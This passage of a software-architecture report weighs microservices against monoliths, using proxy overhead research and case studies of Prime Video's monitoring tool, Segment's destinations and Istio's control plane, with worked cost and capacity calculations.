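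In *Remote Procedure Call as a Managed System Service* (2023), Chen, Wu and colleagues counted four packing and unpacking steps in an ordinary call and its reply, and twelve when both sides have a proxy. In their tests, a sidecar proxy raised 99th-percentile latency by 180 percent and cut the amount of data the connection could carry by 44 percent.

Zhu measured the effect on whole applications. He ran Google's Online Boutique and a hotel-booking application from DeathStarBench with and without Istio, a widely used service mesh whose proxy is called Envoy. Across six kinds of request, Istio raised latency by 27 to 269 percent and processor use by 42 to 163 percent. These tests ran close to the highest load the systems could handle, so the increases might be smaller in a lightly used application.

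Most of the delay came from parsing the messages. A proxy that forwarded bytes without parsing them added about 41 microseconds (millionths of a second). One that parsed messages in gRPC, Google's open-source RPC system, added about 192, of which parsing took 147. The receiving application then had to parse the same message again. A company can therefore avoid much of this delay by having proxies parse messages only where its rules require it.

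Zhu also used his model to estimate the overhead for a million real call patterns from the Chinese company Alibaba. With the simplest kind of proxy, the median added delay was 0.2 milliseconds, but some patterns with long chains and wide fan-outs reached 100 milliseconds. A single overhead figure for microservices would therefore be misleading even within one company. The Alibaba records don't include message sizes or request rates, so Zhu assumed values for them.

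### Making remote calls cheaper

Engineers can reduce this overhead in several ways while keeping the services separate. Chen and colleagues had one shared program on each machine pack messages, instead of each application packing its own. The program applies the rules first and then packs the message once. DeathStarBench ran up to 2.5 times faster with this program than with gRPC and Envoy, but the prototype only works with applications written in Rust.

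*High-level Programming for Application Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AppNet, a system that rearranges the work that proxies do. Developers describe what each function should do to a call, such as logging it or checking it against a firewall rule. A compiler then chooses where each function runs and in what order, and checks that the result is equivalent to what the developers described. For example, the compiler might move a limit on requests from the callers' side to the receiving server, so that the callers' proxies no longer have to keep a shared count.

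AppNet cut call processing time by up to 82 percent and processor use by up to 75 percent. The baseline placed functions at random wherever the rules allowed. In the hotel application as a whole, the median response time fell by 35 percent, or by 49 percent when shared data such as counters could be slightly out of date and logs could differ a little. A simpler method, meant to imitate an informed developer who optimizes each function separately, cut it by 14 percent. The researchers generated the sets of functions randomly because they knew of no collection of real ones, so the gain for an actual company is uncertain.

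Zhu's dissertation goes further with fRPC, a system that deals with the parsing itself. Its compiler puts the few fields a proxy needs into a separate part of the message, where the proxy can read them directly. The proxy forwards the rest without decrypting it. Compared with gRPC and Envoy, fRPC reduced latency by up to 52 percent and processor use by up to 33 percent. Zhu designed it for services that belong to one organisation, which can change both ends of a call together.

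These systems considerably weaken the case for merging services only to avoid the overhead of proxies, though none of them eliminates the network or the queues. AppNet also gets some of its savings from merging on a small scale, by moving functions from the proxy into the service's own process or combining several functions in one place. It can't move functions into the service's process when the company doesn't trust the service's code, because that code could interfere with the security checks. The proxy then has to remain a separate program, and calls still go through the extra steps.

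## Paying for every hand-off: Amazon Prime Video's monitoring tool

In a March 2023 post, engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, reported that they had merged the separately running parts of a monitoring tool into one process and cut its infrastructure cost by over 90 percent. The post surprised many developers because Amazon sells the products the engineers had found too expensive. Amazon has since taken the post offline, but Symmetrical Data Security's *Prime Video Abandons Serverless Distributed Stack for Monolith, saves 90%* (2023) reproduces its text. That copy matches the passages that DevClass' *Reduce costs by 90% by moving from microservices to monolith* quoted at the time.

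The change affected only the monitoring tool, although some coverage, including Virtualization Review's *Prime Video Sparks Serverless Debate by Switching to Monolith*, described it as a change to the whole video service. The tool checks live streams for faults that a viewer would notice, such as a frozen picture, corrupted blocks of the image or out-of-sync sound, and triggers a process to fix them. It does not deliver video to customers.

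### How the first version divided the work

The first version used three products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business: Lambda functions, S3 storage, and Step Functions, which acted as the orchestrator. A stream went through the tool roughly as follows:

1. A Lambda function received the request to monitor the stream and passed it to Step Functions.
2. A media converter split the video into single images, called frames, and uploaded them to S3.
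3. Several defect detectors, each a separate microservice, downloaded the frames and analysed them at the same time on Lambda.
4. Step Functions moved the job from step to step, several times for every second of video, and the tool saved the combined result in S3.

Converting video takes a lot of computing power, so the engineers did it once per stream and let all the detectors share the frames. They also thought they could scale each part independently, but they hit a limit at around 5 percent of the expected load.

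The main cause was the number of state transitions, the moves from one step of a job to the next. AWS limits how many transitions an account can make per second. AWS (2018) raised the standard limit from 400 to 1,000, with short bursts of up to 5,000. The limit is now 5,000 in three regions and 800 elsewhere, and AWS can raise it on request. The engineers called their limit "hard", but did not say whether they had asked for a higher one. They would have needed about twenty times as many transitions to handle the full load, and AWS charges for each one.

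### An illustrative bill

Step Functions charged for each transition, and S3 charged for each frame the tool stored or fetched, so both charges grew with the amount of video. The engineers singled out "Tier-1" S3 requests, the more expensive class, which includes uploads.

AWS lists $25 per million transitions in its US East region. For S3 in the same region, Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists $5 per million uploads and $0.40 per million downloads. Amazon did not publish its actual quantities, so those in the following bill are invented. Suppose each stream needs three transitions per second, the converter stores five frames per second, and each of five detectors downloads every frame.

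| Charge | Number per stream per second | One stream for an hour | 1,000 streams for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transitions | 3 | $0.27 | $194,400 |
| Frames uploaded | 5 | $0.09 | $64,800 |
| Frames downloaded | 25 | $0.036 | $25,920 |
| Total | | $0.396 | $285,120 |

Each line is the number of streams multiplied by the number of seconds, the hand-offs per second and the price per hand-off. A hand-off costs a four-hundredth of a cent, but 1,000 streams at three hand-offs per second each make almost 7.8 billion of them in 30 days. The bill excludes computing, which Lambda charges for separately.

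At three transitions per second for each stream, the tool can monitor 333 streams under an account limit of 1,000 transitions per second, and 1,666 under a limit of 5,000.

### One process, and several copies of it

The engineers put the converter, the detectors and the orchestration into a single process. The converter now passed frames to the detectors through memory, and the process moved between steps without Step Functions. This removed both charges in the illustrative bill, except for a small number of uploads for the final results. The process ran in a container on machines rented by the hour or second, at a price that did not depend on the number of function calls.

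The parts stayed the same, and the engineers reused much of the code. CodeOpinion's *Distributed isn't Microservices, In-Process isn't a Monolith* therefore describes this as a change to the physical boundaries but not the logical one. That description fits the published account well.

After the merge, all the detectors had to fit on one machine, whereas each had previously run as a separate service with its own capacity. The team kept adding detectors until one machine could no longer run them all. The engineers then ran several copies of the whole program, gave each copy a different set of detectors, and used a Lambda function to forward each request to the right copies.

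Each copy converts the video for itself, so a stream that needs detectors in three copies is converted three times. The engineers found this cheaper than converting once and storing the result, though they acknowledged that storing it might seem cheaper. For this tool, repeating an expensive computation cost less than moving its results between machines. The remaining physical boundaries now separated groups of detectors, and frames no longer had to cross them.

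### What Amazon did not publish

The post gives the saving as 90 percent but doesn't give either version's cost or specify whether the figure refers to total spending or cost per stream. The first version covered only the streams with the most viewers, while the merged one covers all of them, so if total spending fell by 90 percent, the cost per stream fell by more.

The post also doesn't break the saving down. In one redesign, the engineers removed the transition charges and most of the S3 charges, and moved the computing from Lambda to long-running machines. If computing cost the same before and after, hand-offs must have made up over 90 percent of the old bill, but computing may well have become cheaper too. According to DevClass, Sam Newman, a consultant who has written books on microservices, said the case had more to do with the pricing of functions and long-running machines than with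 anything else. Functions are good value for a program that is often idle, but this one always had streams to monitor.

The most important omission is a comparison with an improved distributed version. The engineers wrote that they had first considered fixing the problems separately, but gave no results. The Prime Video team must have been using Standard workflows in Step Functions, since it paid for each transition. One possible fix was to switch to Express workflows, which AWS had introduced in 2019. These have no charge per transition and almost no limit on the transition rate, and AWS's *What is Step Functions?* recommends them for processing streaming data. In a test by AWS, 1,000 runs of the same 17-step job cost $0.42 as a Standard workflow and $0.01 as an Express one.

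An Express workflow can run for at most five minutes, so the team would have had to cut each stream into short jobs. A step may also occasionally run twice, which could produce duplicate alerts. If the monitoring could work within those limits, the $194,400 for transitions in the illustrative bill would fall to about $850 at AWS's listed prices. Packing the five frames from each second into one file would cut the S3 charges by four-fifths but add a delay of up to a second. Together the two changes would reduce the illustrative bill by about 93 percent while keeping all the services separate.

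The quantities in this calculation are invented, so it can't show how much Prime Video would have saved. But it does mean that a saving of over 90 percent isn't evidence by itself that the team had to merge the services. The merged version may still have been cheaper and simpler to run than the best distributed one.

### The dispute

In *Even Amazon can't make sense of serverless or microservices* (May 2023), David Heinemeier Hansson presented the case as proof that microservices had failed in practice. Hansson created the web framework Ruby on Rails and had defended monoliths since 2016. He accepted that separate services make sense between the many teams of a company like Amazon, but he objected to putting network calls inside "a single, coherent team and application", which he called madness in almost all cases.

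The monitoring tool fits that description, so Hansson was right on this narrower point. In Usable Bits' *Scaling the Prime Video audio/video monitoring service*, an engineer who worked on the tool recalls a single team of more than 20 people, with separate groups for capture devices, detection algorithms and infrastructure. The Prime Video engineers concluded that the distributed approach "wasn't bringing a lot of benefits" in their case.

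Hansson's general conclusion needs much more evidence than one tool can provide. The charges that hurt Prime Video came from a product that bills for every step and from sending every frame through storage. Ordinary long-running microservices that call each other directly would have avoided both charges, though they would still have had to pack and send the frames. When quoting the post, Hansson also left out the engineers' remark that serverless components had been a good choice for building the tool quickly, which is the main point of the opposing argument.

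Adrian Cockcroft, who by then had also been an executive at AWS, made that argument two days later in *So many bad takes*. He wrote that the team had followed a path he had recommended for years under the name "Serverless First", in which developers build a prototype quickly from functions and then move the parts with heavy, steady traffic into containers. He considered the result a single microservice and thought it was a mistake to call it a monolith.

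The history supports him on the prototype. The post says that nobody had designed the original tool for large scale, and the engineer recalls the first version as a recent proof of concept. But the post also says that the design should, in theory, have let each part scale independently, so its builders expected more from it than from a throwaway prototype. zwischenzugs' *Monoliths, Microservervices and Mainframes* says that vendors had sold serverless computing on the promise that customers would not have to redesign their software as it grew. It also criticizes Cockcroft for contrasting "hours" of serverless development with "months" of traditional development, since this compares the best case of one with the worst case of the other. Prime Video didn't say how long the first version took to build, so nobody can check whether starting with a single process would have been slower.

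Considered as an application in its own right, the tool is a monolith because its parts now ship and run together, but within Prime Video as a whole it is one service among many. Cockcroft's label is defensible, but the engineers still removed physical boundaries between parts they had themselves called microservices. He also conceded that the industry had oversold microservices as the answer to everything.

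Werner Vogels, still Amazon's chief technology officer, replied on his blog the day after Hansson's post. Slashdot's *Monoliths Are Not Dinosaurs* quotes his rule of thumb that engineers should revisit an architecture with every order of magnitude of growth. In November 2022, before the controversy, he had similarly written on All Things Distributed that Amazon's designs began to crack with every few orders of magnitude of growth.

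The tool needed to grow about twentyfold, so it was due for a review under this rule. But the rule does not help engineers choose between dividing and merging. Amazon's engineers planned for tenfold growth in 1998 and proposed dividing their software, while Prime Video's engineers faced similar growth and merged theirs. A Slashdot commenter said that most businesses will not triple in size within a decade, and so would rarely need the rule.

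Vogels advised that combining services is worth trying when they always contribute to the response together, have exactly the same scaling and performance needs, face the same security threats, and belong to one team. The monitoring tool's services always contributed together and belonged to one team, and the post does not cover security. The tool did not fully meet the scaling condition, because the detectors outgrew a single machine and the engineers had to duplicate the converter along with them. They merged the parts anyway, since the extra conversion cost less than the hand-offs.

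## What each additional service costs to run: the Segment case

Prime Video's charges rose with the amount of video it checked. Other costs rise with the number of services, even when the services together do no more work than before. If the online shop moved gift cards out of payment into a service of their own, it would sell no more goods, but the new service would need:

- spare computing capacity for a sudden rush
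- a deployment pipeline, the automated steps that test a new version and put it into operation
- monitoring, with alarms for when the service slows down or stops
- an engineer on call to answer those alarms at night
- updates to its libraries, the packages of code that it shares with other programs

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the data company Segment, gave a similar list in Changelog's *Segment's transition back to a monorepo*. He thought Segment would have spent all its time on tooling and never got off the ground if it had started with microservices.

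Each service can take little work to run. By 2017 Segment had more than 140 services of one kind, and three engineers spent most of their time keeping them running. If each engineer worked 160 hours a month, the three together spent less than three and a half hours a month on each service.

### Spare capacity

Suppose the load on a service averages *m* units and typically strays from that average by *s* units, its standard deviation. To be fairly safe, the owner reserves capacity for *k* standard deviations above the average, or *m* + *ks* units. For *n* similar services, the owner has to reserve *n*(*m* + *ks*) units.

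If one program does all the work, the average total load is still *nm*. The fluctuations partly cancel, because demand for some kinds of work is low when demand for others is high. When the loads are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to *ns*², so the standard deviation of the total is √*n*·*s*. The pool therefore needs *nm* + *k*√*n*·*s*.

With 140 services, *m* = *s* = 10 and *k* = 3, separate services need 140 × (10 + 30) = 5,600 units. The pool needs 1,400 + 3 × √140 × 10, or about 1,755. The average load is 1,400 in both cases, but the spare capacity falls from 4,200 units to about 355.

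The pool is also less likely to run out of capacity, although it has less to spare in total. If the load on one service jumps from 10 units to 100, that service runs out at 40, while a pool with 355 spare units can usually absorb the extra 90. Suppose the loads follow an exponential distribution, a lopsided pattern in which the standard deviation equals the average. Each separate service then exceeds its 40 units about 1.8 percent of the time, and at any moment there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one of the 140 is over its limit. The pool exceeds its 1,755 units about 0.25 percent of the time.

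Pooling helps less when loads rise together, such as when all customers are busy at the same time of day. If every pair of loads has a correlation of *ρ*, from 0 for unrelated loads to 1 for loads that move in step, the pool needs *nm* + *ks*√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*).

| Correlation between loads | Separate services | One pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,600 | 1,755 |
| 0.1 | 5,600 | 2,770 |
| 0.5 | 5,600 | 4,380 |
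| 1 | 5,600 | 5,600 |

Even a weak correlation removes more than a quarter of the saving.

The formula also assumes that the owner reserves a fixed amount of capacity. Autoscaling instead starts more copies of a service when its load grows and stops them when the load falls. Segment gave the example of an application that needs 100 containers by day and 10 at night, which would waste 90 every night without autoscaling. But new copies take time to start, so autoscaling works better for the difference between day and night than for jumps that take seconds, where the advantage of pooling is largest.

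### From one queue to 140 services

Segment collects events from its customers' websites and apps, such as a visitor adding an item to a basket, and forwards them to products it calls destinations, such as Google Analytics. The engineer Alexandra Noonan described the history of its services in *Goodbye Microservices* (2018), which Segment published before Twilio bought the company.

In 2013 one program took events from a single queue and sent them to every destination. When a destination stopped responding, the program put its failed events back in the queue to retry later. These retries filled the queue and delayed events for the other destinations. Such failures are common when there are many destinations. Twilio's *Centrifuge* (2018) uses 99.9 percent as an example of a destination's availability. If 200 destinations each had that availability and failed independently, at least one would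 be down about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.999^200).

In 2014 Segment gave each destination its own queue and service. A new program, the router, copied each event into the right queues. If Google Analytics slowed down, only its queue grew. Noonan (2020), in *To Microservices and Back Again*, lists four engineers at the company in 2014 and ten in 2015, while French-Owen recalled 10 to 15 at the time of the change.

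At first, the services' code stayed in one repository, a shared store for code and its history. A failing test for one destination then blocked releases for all of them, so the team gave each destination a separate repository. French-Owen also expected separate repositories to work well because he thought the companies behind the destinations would contribute code, but Segment's own engineers ended up writing it.

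Segment was soon adding about three destinations a month, each with its own repository, queue and service. The services' loads ranged from a few events a day to thousands per second, and some mainly needed processor time while others needed memory. The engineers had too little time to tune each service, so they applied one autoscaling rule to all of them, according to InfoQ (2020). When a large customer switched on a little-used destination, that destination's service could not scale up fast enough, and an alarm woke an engineer to add capacity by hand.

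In the merged program, destinations that need processor time share machines with those that need memory, and the large pool absorbs jumps in load. Noonan reported that the alarms for small destinations had stopped, as the pooling calculation would predict. Segment probably saved less capacity than it would have if the loads had been independent, because each active source of customer data fed 2.1 destinations on average, so a burst from one source could raise more than one load at once.

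### Shared libraries that drift apart

Many destinations needed the same functions, such as finding a user's name. Some customers' events had a field called "name", while others had "firstName" and "lastName" or "first_name" and "last_name". Segment's engineers wrote a shared library with one function that handled all of these forms, so they didn't have to rewrite it for each destination.

A shared library saves developers work when they write a service, but every service contains its own copy, so each later improvement to the library has to be released in every service. Noonan's slides list ten steps for releasing a library change in one service, including three pull requests (proposed changes to the code), tests in trial and live environments, and monitoring. For 140 services, that comes to 1,400 steps. She told Changelog that such an update could take the whole team up to a week.

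The shared library had made the services more alike, but they gradually became less alike because engineers in a hurry updated it only in the service they were working on. Eventually, one service might use version 1.1.0, another 1.5.3 and a third 2.1.1. Before changing any of them, an engineer had to find out which version it used and how that version behaved. The team also put off large improvements because nobody wanted to release them everywhere.

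The drift came from separate repositories and separate releases more than from separate processes. Segment could have kept the code for all 140 services in one repository, required a single version of each library and automated the releases. Noonan acknowledged that the team could have built tools to automate rollouts, but by then it had the capacity problems as well. InfoQ's *Microservices from the Trenches* quotes her as saying that a company almost needs a dedicated team for such tooling, and Segment did not have one.

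### How Centrifuge replaced the queues

The separate queues had not fully solved the original problem either. Suppose a destination accepts 1,000 events per second from each customer, and customer A sends 50,000 at once. If Segment respects the limit, customers B and C wait 50 seconds behind A in that destination's queue. By April 2017 some data arrived 20 to 30 minutes late, although Segment aimed for a delay of less than 10 seconds.

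To isolate customers from one another, Segment needed a queue for every combination of customer data source and destination. It had 42,000 active sources sending to an average of 2.1 destinations each, or about 88,000 combinations. Its engineers found only one queueing product that could handle so many, and it cost too much. They built their own system, Centrifuge, which worked like this in 2018:

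1. A program called a Director receives an event and records it in a database that no other Director is using.
2. The Director sends the event to the merged destination program, which translates it into the destination's format and passes it on.
3. If the destination has a temporary fault, the Director tries again later, with longer and longer pauses between attempts.
4. If the event is still undelivered after four hours, Centrifuge moves it to an archive.

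An ordinary queue releases events in the order they arrived. A database can return them in any order, so the engineers could deliver B's and C's events before A's by changing a query, without copying the data into another queue. Twilio describes the result as "virtual" queues. Each customer's events stayed separate in the records, and 80 to 300 Directors shared the work of delivering them.

The merger depended on Centrifuge, which sent each event directly to the merged program. With the old queues, every copy of the program would have had to check all 140 queues for work.

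In March 2018, about a month after Segment had moved all its traffic to Centrifuge, a destination that normally received 16,000 requests per second began to fail. For about 90 minutes, successful deliveries to it fell to around 15 percent of the usual level. Centrifuge held about 85 million events and delivered them within half an hour of the destination's recovery. Deliveries to other destinations continued normally. Segment had split its program in 2014 to get this protection, and Centrifuge now provided it with all the destinations in one program. Noonan later concluded that the queue had been the root problem and that the team could have fixed it without microservices.

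### What the merger itself achieved

To show that the team was working faster, Noonan reported that it had made 32 improvements to the shared libraries while it had microservices and 46 a year later. That is 44 percent more, but she did not say how long either period was, and the merger was not the only change.

Segment had also changed its tests, which used to contact the destinations' real servers. An expired password could make them fail, and the full set took up to an hour. A new tool called Traffic Recorder saved a destination's replies the first time a test ran and played them back in later runs. The tests for all 140 destinations then finished in milliseconds, although recorded replies can't reveal that a destination has since changed its interface. Segment could have used the same method with separate services.

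Centrifuge freed engineers from dealing with blocked queues, which probably left them more time for the libraries. Building it had also taken nine months and the work of five engineers. Noonan's slides show that Segment's engineering staff grew from 50 in 2017 to 89 in 2018, but not how many people worked on destinations.

The count understates the benefit in one respect, because each of the 46 improvements reached every destination, whereas some earlier ones had reached only a few. One engineer could now release a library change in minutes. The single release and the shared capacity came directly from merging the services. Segment might have achieved the rest of the gain by keeping 140 services and using one repository, recorded tests and Centrifuge, but it never tried that combination.

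### Losses, and later versions

Noonan also named disadvantages of the merged program. A bug in the code for one destination could crash the program for all of them. Upgrading a library for one destination could break others and force the engineers to update those too. The merged core-banking services had the same constraint.

Caching also became less effective. Each process keeps recently used customer settings in its memory to avoid fetching them again. Suppose a small destination receives 6,000 events an hour. If it has three processes of its own, each handles 2,000 of them and nearly always has the settings it needs in memory. If the events are spread over 3,000 shared processes, each handles only two of them an hour and will usually have to fetch the settings. Segment accepted this loss at first and later added Redis, a separate in-memory store that all the processes can use. InfoQ reports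 that Redis became another system the team had to expand as traffic grew, and that processes had crashed when it was unavailable.

Segment also lost some visibility, because having a queue for each destination had let engineers see at once which one was in trouble. By 2020 they had added a way to inspect the memory of a failing process, and a wrapper around each copy of the program to improve isolation. The destination program was still a monolith that year. Other parts of the company continued to use microservices, though French-Owen said in 2018 that Segment was considering merging a few more services, partly because copying data between them was expensive.

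Segment rebuilt Centrifuge soon afterwards. Its databases were expensive, and the team could start only a limited number at once, according to All Global News' *Segment's System Redesign*. In September 2019 a new version replaced them with Kafka, which stores and passes on streams of messages, and infrastructure costs fell to about a tenth. By then the team had also moved its containers to Amazon's Kubernetes service. The saving came after the destinations had merged, so it is not evidence in favor of merging them.

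Newer destinations still share a repository. Twilio's *Build a Destination* says each one has its own folder and uses a common core library. Outside companies now contribute code, as French-Owen had hoped. Segment's developers review it and normally release changes on Wednesdays, according to Twilio's *Destinations*. The instructions do not specify how many services run the code.

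## What separate services gain: independent teams, releases and scaling, and why Istio gained little

Segment's merged program ships the code for every destination in one release. That can suit a small group of engineers, but when dozens of teams work on one program, a shared release can delay them all. Ghemawat and colleagues surveyed infrastructure teams at Google and found that most developers split their applications for one of four reasons: to scale the parts separately, to contain crashes, to keep interfaces clear, or to release the parts at different times.

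### Releasing without waiting

Suppose 20 teams work on the online shop's monolith and release it together every week. Each team's changes have a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that stops the release. The chance that all 20 teams' changes are free of such faults is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so a fault delays everyone in 64 percent of weeks. If each team releases its own service, only that team's faults can delay the release, which happens in 5 percent of weeks. With three teams, the shared release would be late in 14 percent of weeks, so a small company has much less to gain.

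The example exaggerates the difference somewhat. Developers of a monolith can remove the faulty change and release the rest, or use a feature flag, a switch that keeps new code inactive until someone turns it on. Separate releases help only with changes that stay inside one service. If a new kind of discount affects the catalogue, the basket and payment, three teams have to coordinate the order of their releases, while the developers of a monolith can change all three parts at once.

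Atlassian makes the project-tracking program Jira. Harris reports in *Microservices vs. monolithic architecture* that as the company grew from about 15 microservices to more than 1,300, it went from one update a week to two or three a day, and teams in five development centres no longer depended on a central program. Harris writes marketing for Atlassian, which sells a tool for keeping track of microservices.

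*Microservice Teams*, a talk by Peters (2024), also from Atlassian, suggests that some of the gain came before Atlassian divided the code. The cloud version of the monolith had already gone from weekly to daily releases, helped by feature flags. Atlassian also moved to Amazon's cloud and replaced a separate copy of the program for each customer with shared ones, so the effect of dividing the code is hard to isolate. Peters admitted not knowing whether the new architecture had really changed how the company works.

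The growth required a lot of shared tooling. Engineers first listed the services and their owners in a spreadsheet, which became unmanageable at more than 200 services, so they built a searchable catalogue. Another tool, Micros, creates a new service from a template in minutes instead of a day. By 2024, Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's program for shared documents, consisted of around 17,000 components, each with its own container configuration and deployment pipeline. Peters did not say how many of them were microservices, so this figure is not comparable with the 1,300.

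Separate services can also use different programming languages, because they only need to share a message format. The shop could write its fraud checks in Python, which has many statistical libraries, and its catalogue in a faster language. In practice, companies limit the choice. An Atlassian engineering guide lists three standard options for services: Java or Kotlin, Node.js, and Python. Each further language would need its own templates, libraries and monitoring.

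### Scaling one part alone

Suppose the shop's catalogue keeps a 28-gigabyte search index in memory but needs only two processor cores for all its traffic, while the fraud check in payment needs one gigabyte and 40 cores. Every copy of the monolith has to hold the index. On machines with 4 cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, the owner needs 11 copies to get the 42 cores that the two parts need, and so stores the index 11 times. If the two parts are separate services, the catalogue can run on two of these machines, in case one fails, and the fraud check can run on ten 4-core machines with little memory.

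The costs below use $0.08 an hour per core and $0.01 an hour per gigabyte, the Microsoft Azure rates assumed in *Monolithic vs. Microservice Architecture* (Blinowski, Ojdowska and Przybyłek, 2022).

| Arrangement | Machines | Cores | Memory | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith, small machines | 11 with 4 cores and 32 GB | 44 | 352 GB | $7.04 |
| Two services | 2 with 4 cores and 32 GB, 10 with 4 cores and 4 GB | 48 | 104 GB | $4.88 |
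| Monolith, larger machines | 6 with 8 cores and 32 GB | 48 | 192 GB | $5.76 |
| Monolith, one very large machine | 1 with 44 cores and 32 GB | 44 | 32 GB | $3.84 |

Dividing the program saves 31 percent compared with running 11 small copies. The saving shrinks with larger machines because more cores share each index. One very large machine would be cheapest, but the shop would go offline if it failed, and adding a second would raise the cost to $7.68. The two services also cannot pool their spare capacity as fully as a single program can. Separate scaling therefore saves the most when the parts need very different resources and the load is too large for one or two machines.

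Blinowski and colleagues also benchmarked a small application that they wrote as a monolith and as microservices, each in both Java and C#. It has two functions: City, which looks up a city's record, and Route, which computes a short route through 10,000 random points. In the microservice version, a gateway passes each request to the right service. Ten threads, simulating ten simultaneous users, sent 1,000 City requests or 100 Route requests, and the researchers repeated each run 20 times.

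On one PC with six cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, the monolith handled more than twice as many City requests per second as the microservices in C#, and 1.37 times as many in Java. It handled only slightly more Route requests, because the calculation takes much longer than forwarding the request.

In Azure, the researchers ran between 1 and 20 copies of a service. Route gained most from the first few additional copies, when a single step, such as going from one copy to three, raised its throughput by up to 148 percent. City never gained more than 9 percent. Going from 10 copies to 15 raised Route's throughput little or not at all, and going to 20 reduced it. Several copies on powerful machines gave the highest throughput, but among arrangements of similar cost, the monolith did better.

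The benchmark is a weak test of separate scaling. The researchers ran only one copy of the monolith, so the gains from adding copies of a service show the value of more machines, which a monolith could have used too. They tested one service at a time, so the two services never competed for memory or processors, and the application had no database. They also simulated only ten users, too few to support Nuthalapati's use of the benchmark as evidence that microservices achieve higher throughput under heavy concurrent load. Earlier experiments that Blinowski and colleagues review conflict. Ueda and colleagues measured 79 percent lower performance for microservices on the same hardware, while Garces and colleagues found that microservices cut infrastructure costs by 13 percent.

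### When versions meet

Teams that release separately have to make different versions of their services work together. If three services each have two versions in use, there are 8 combinations (2^3), and with ten services there are 1,024. Many of these don't matter, because not every service communicates with every other, but the teams still can't test them all.

The study that Ghemawat and colleagues cite, which traced two-thirds of serious failures to such mixing, covered only failures that happen during software upgrades. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 of these failures, in systems such as the database Cassandra and the messaging system Kafka. They classed 82 as catastrophic, meaning that the failures affected all or most users. Ghemawat and colleagues call the failures "catastrophic" in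 their introduction and do not mention the restriction to upgrades there, although they describe the result correctly later.

Incompatible versions cause a much smaller share of failures overall. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier random sample of 198 failures in distributed systems, only 7 of which were upgrade failures. If two-thirds of those 7 came from incompatible versions, they made up about 2 percent of the sample. Upgrades matter more in serious outages. In a study of 597 cloud outages, 16 percent involved a hardware or software upgrade.

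Small changes can cause a failure. Developers of the file system HDFS had numbered types of storage by their position in a list. When they inserted a new type in the middle, the numbers of the later types went up by one, so the same number referred to different types in old and new versions. In Kafka, a new version could read an old version's message but interpreted a default setting in it differently.

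Of the incompatibilities, 60 percent concerned stored data and 40 percent network messages. A monolith can also have problems with stored data, because its new version must read what the old one wrote. Incompatible messages between versions caused about a quarter of the 123 failures, and these are the closest match to the problem that separate releases create. But they occurred between copies of one program during a gradual upgrade. A monolith running as several copies has the same risk until every copy is upgraded, whereas independently released services have it for as long as they run.

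Better tests could catch many of these failures. In the cases with known version numbers, 63 percent were found only after release, yet more than 80 percent of all the failures can be reproduced by upgrading from one version to the next. A testing tool that Zhang and colleagues built found 20 previously unknown upgrade failures in four systems. *UpFuzz*, by Han, P C and colleagues (2026), presents a later tool from members of the same group that tests for incompatible data formats in storage systems.

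### Istio's checklist

The developers of the service mesh Istio originally built part of it as microservices too. Google, IBM and the ride company Lyft released it in 2017. A group of programs called the control plane configures its proxies, and at first consisted of five services:

- Pilot sent the proxies their instructions for routing traffic.
- Citadel issued the certificates with which services prove their identity.
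- Galley checked and distributed configuration.
- Injector added a proxy to each new copy of a customer's service.
- Mixer enforced access rules and collected measurements.

In 2020, the developers merged four of the five into one program, istiod. Their announcement, Istio's *Introducing istiod* (2020), goes through the usual reasons for separate services and explains why each failed to apply:

| Possible benefit | Situation in Istio |
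|---|---|
| A suitable language for each part | The whole control plane was written in Go |
| A separate team to run each part | One team or person usually ran everything |
| Separate releases | All parts came out together, in the same version |
| Separate scaling | Configuring the proxies accounted for most of the cost |
| Separate permissions | A break-in at any of several services would do nearly equal damage |

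In theory, Istio's components could be released separately, but the developers had never tested or supported mixed versions, such as one version of Citadel with another version of Pilot. Posta (2020), in *Istio as an example of when NOT to do Microservices*, notes that users had to upgrade every part of the control plane for each new version.

Istio's developers had misjudged who would run the software. According to *The Monolith Strikes Back* (Mendonça, Box and colleagues, 2021), many of them had built and operated a similar system inside Google, and they wrongly assumed that their users' experience would be like their own. They had divided the software into services to match their own development teams, as software developers often do, but it was customers who installed and ran those services.

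For those customers, even starting Istio was complicated. *Simplified Istio (istiod)* (Manolache and Ryan, 2019), the design document for the merger, describes the order in which the parts had to start. Citadel had to start first and issue certificates to the others. Pilot then had to wait for Galley. Injector could start as soon as it had a certificate, but the proxies it added didn't work until Pilot was ready. Inside one program, the code sets this order, and the parts no longer need certificates to communicate.

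Istio differs from the shop most clearly in scaling. Large installations needed several copies of Pilot, but usually only one each of Galley and Injector, apart from spares. Each additional copy of istiod therefore needlessly duplicates the functions of Galley and Injector. In the shop, such a copy wasted 28 gigabytes of memory, but in Istio the extra functions use few resources. The merged parts can also share a cache, whereas Pilot and Galley each kept their own.

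In a parallel project, the developers moved Mixer's work into the proxies instead of merging it into istiod. Each copy of the proxy now enforces the rules and reports measurements itself, without a central service.

Several boundaries remained. The proxy, Envoy, is written in C++ for speed and runs beside each copy of a customer's service, so it differs from the control plane in language and location. A small helper program beside each proxy creates the proxy's private keys there. Companies can still use an outside certificate authority, or run a copy of istiod for a single task, such as issuing certificates. Within istiod, the developers kept logical boundaries between the old components.

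Mendonça and colleagues write that the change has made users' lives better, but give no before-and-after measurements. Three of the four worked at Google, so this is largely the project's own judgement. The checklist is stronger evidence, because most of its entries are facts about how people built, released and used Istio. Mendonça and colleagues conclude from it, fairly narrowly, that developers should be wary of shipping many microservices to customers who have to run them.

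### Moving the proxies

Istio's developers later changed a different boundary, the one between each service and its proxy. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and a pod typically holds one copy of a service. In Istio's original design, every pod also contained a proxy, called a sidecar. According to youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, sidecars nearly double resource consumption, and each mesh upgrade requires restarting all workloads. Proxy releases therefore disrupted the applications, even though the proxy was a separate program.

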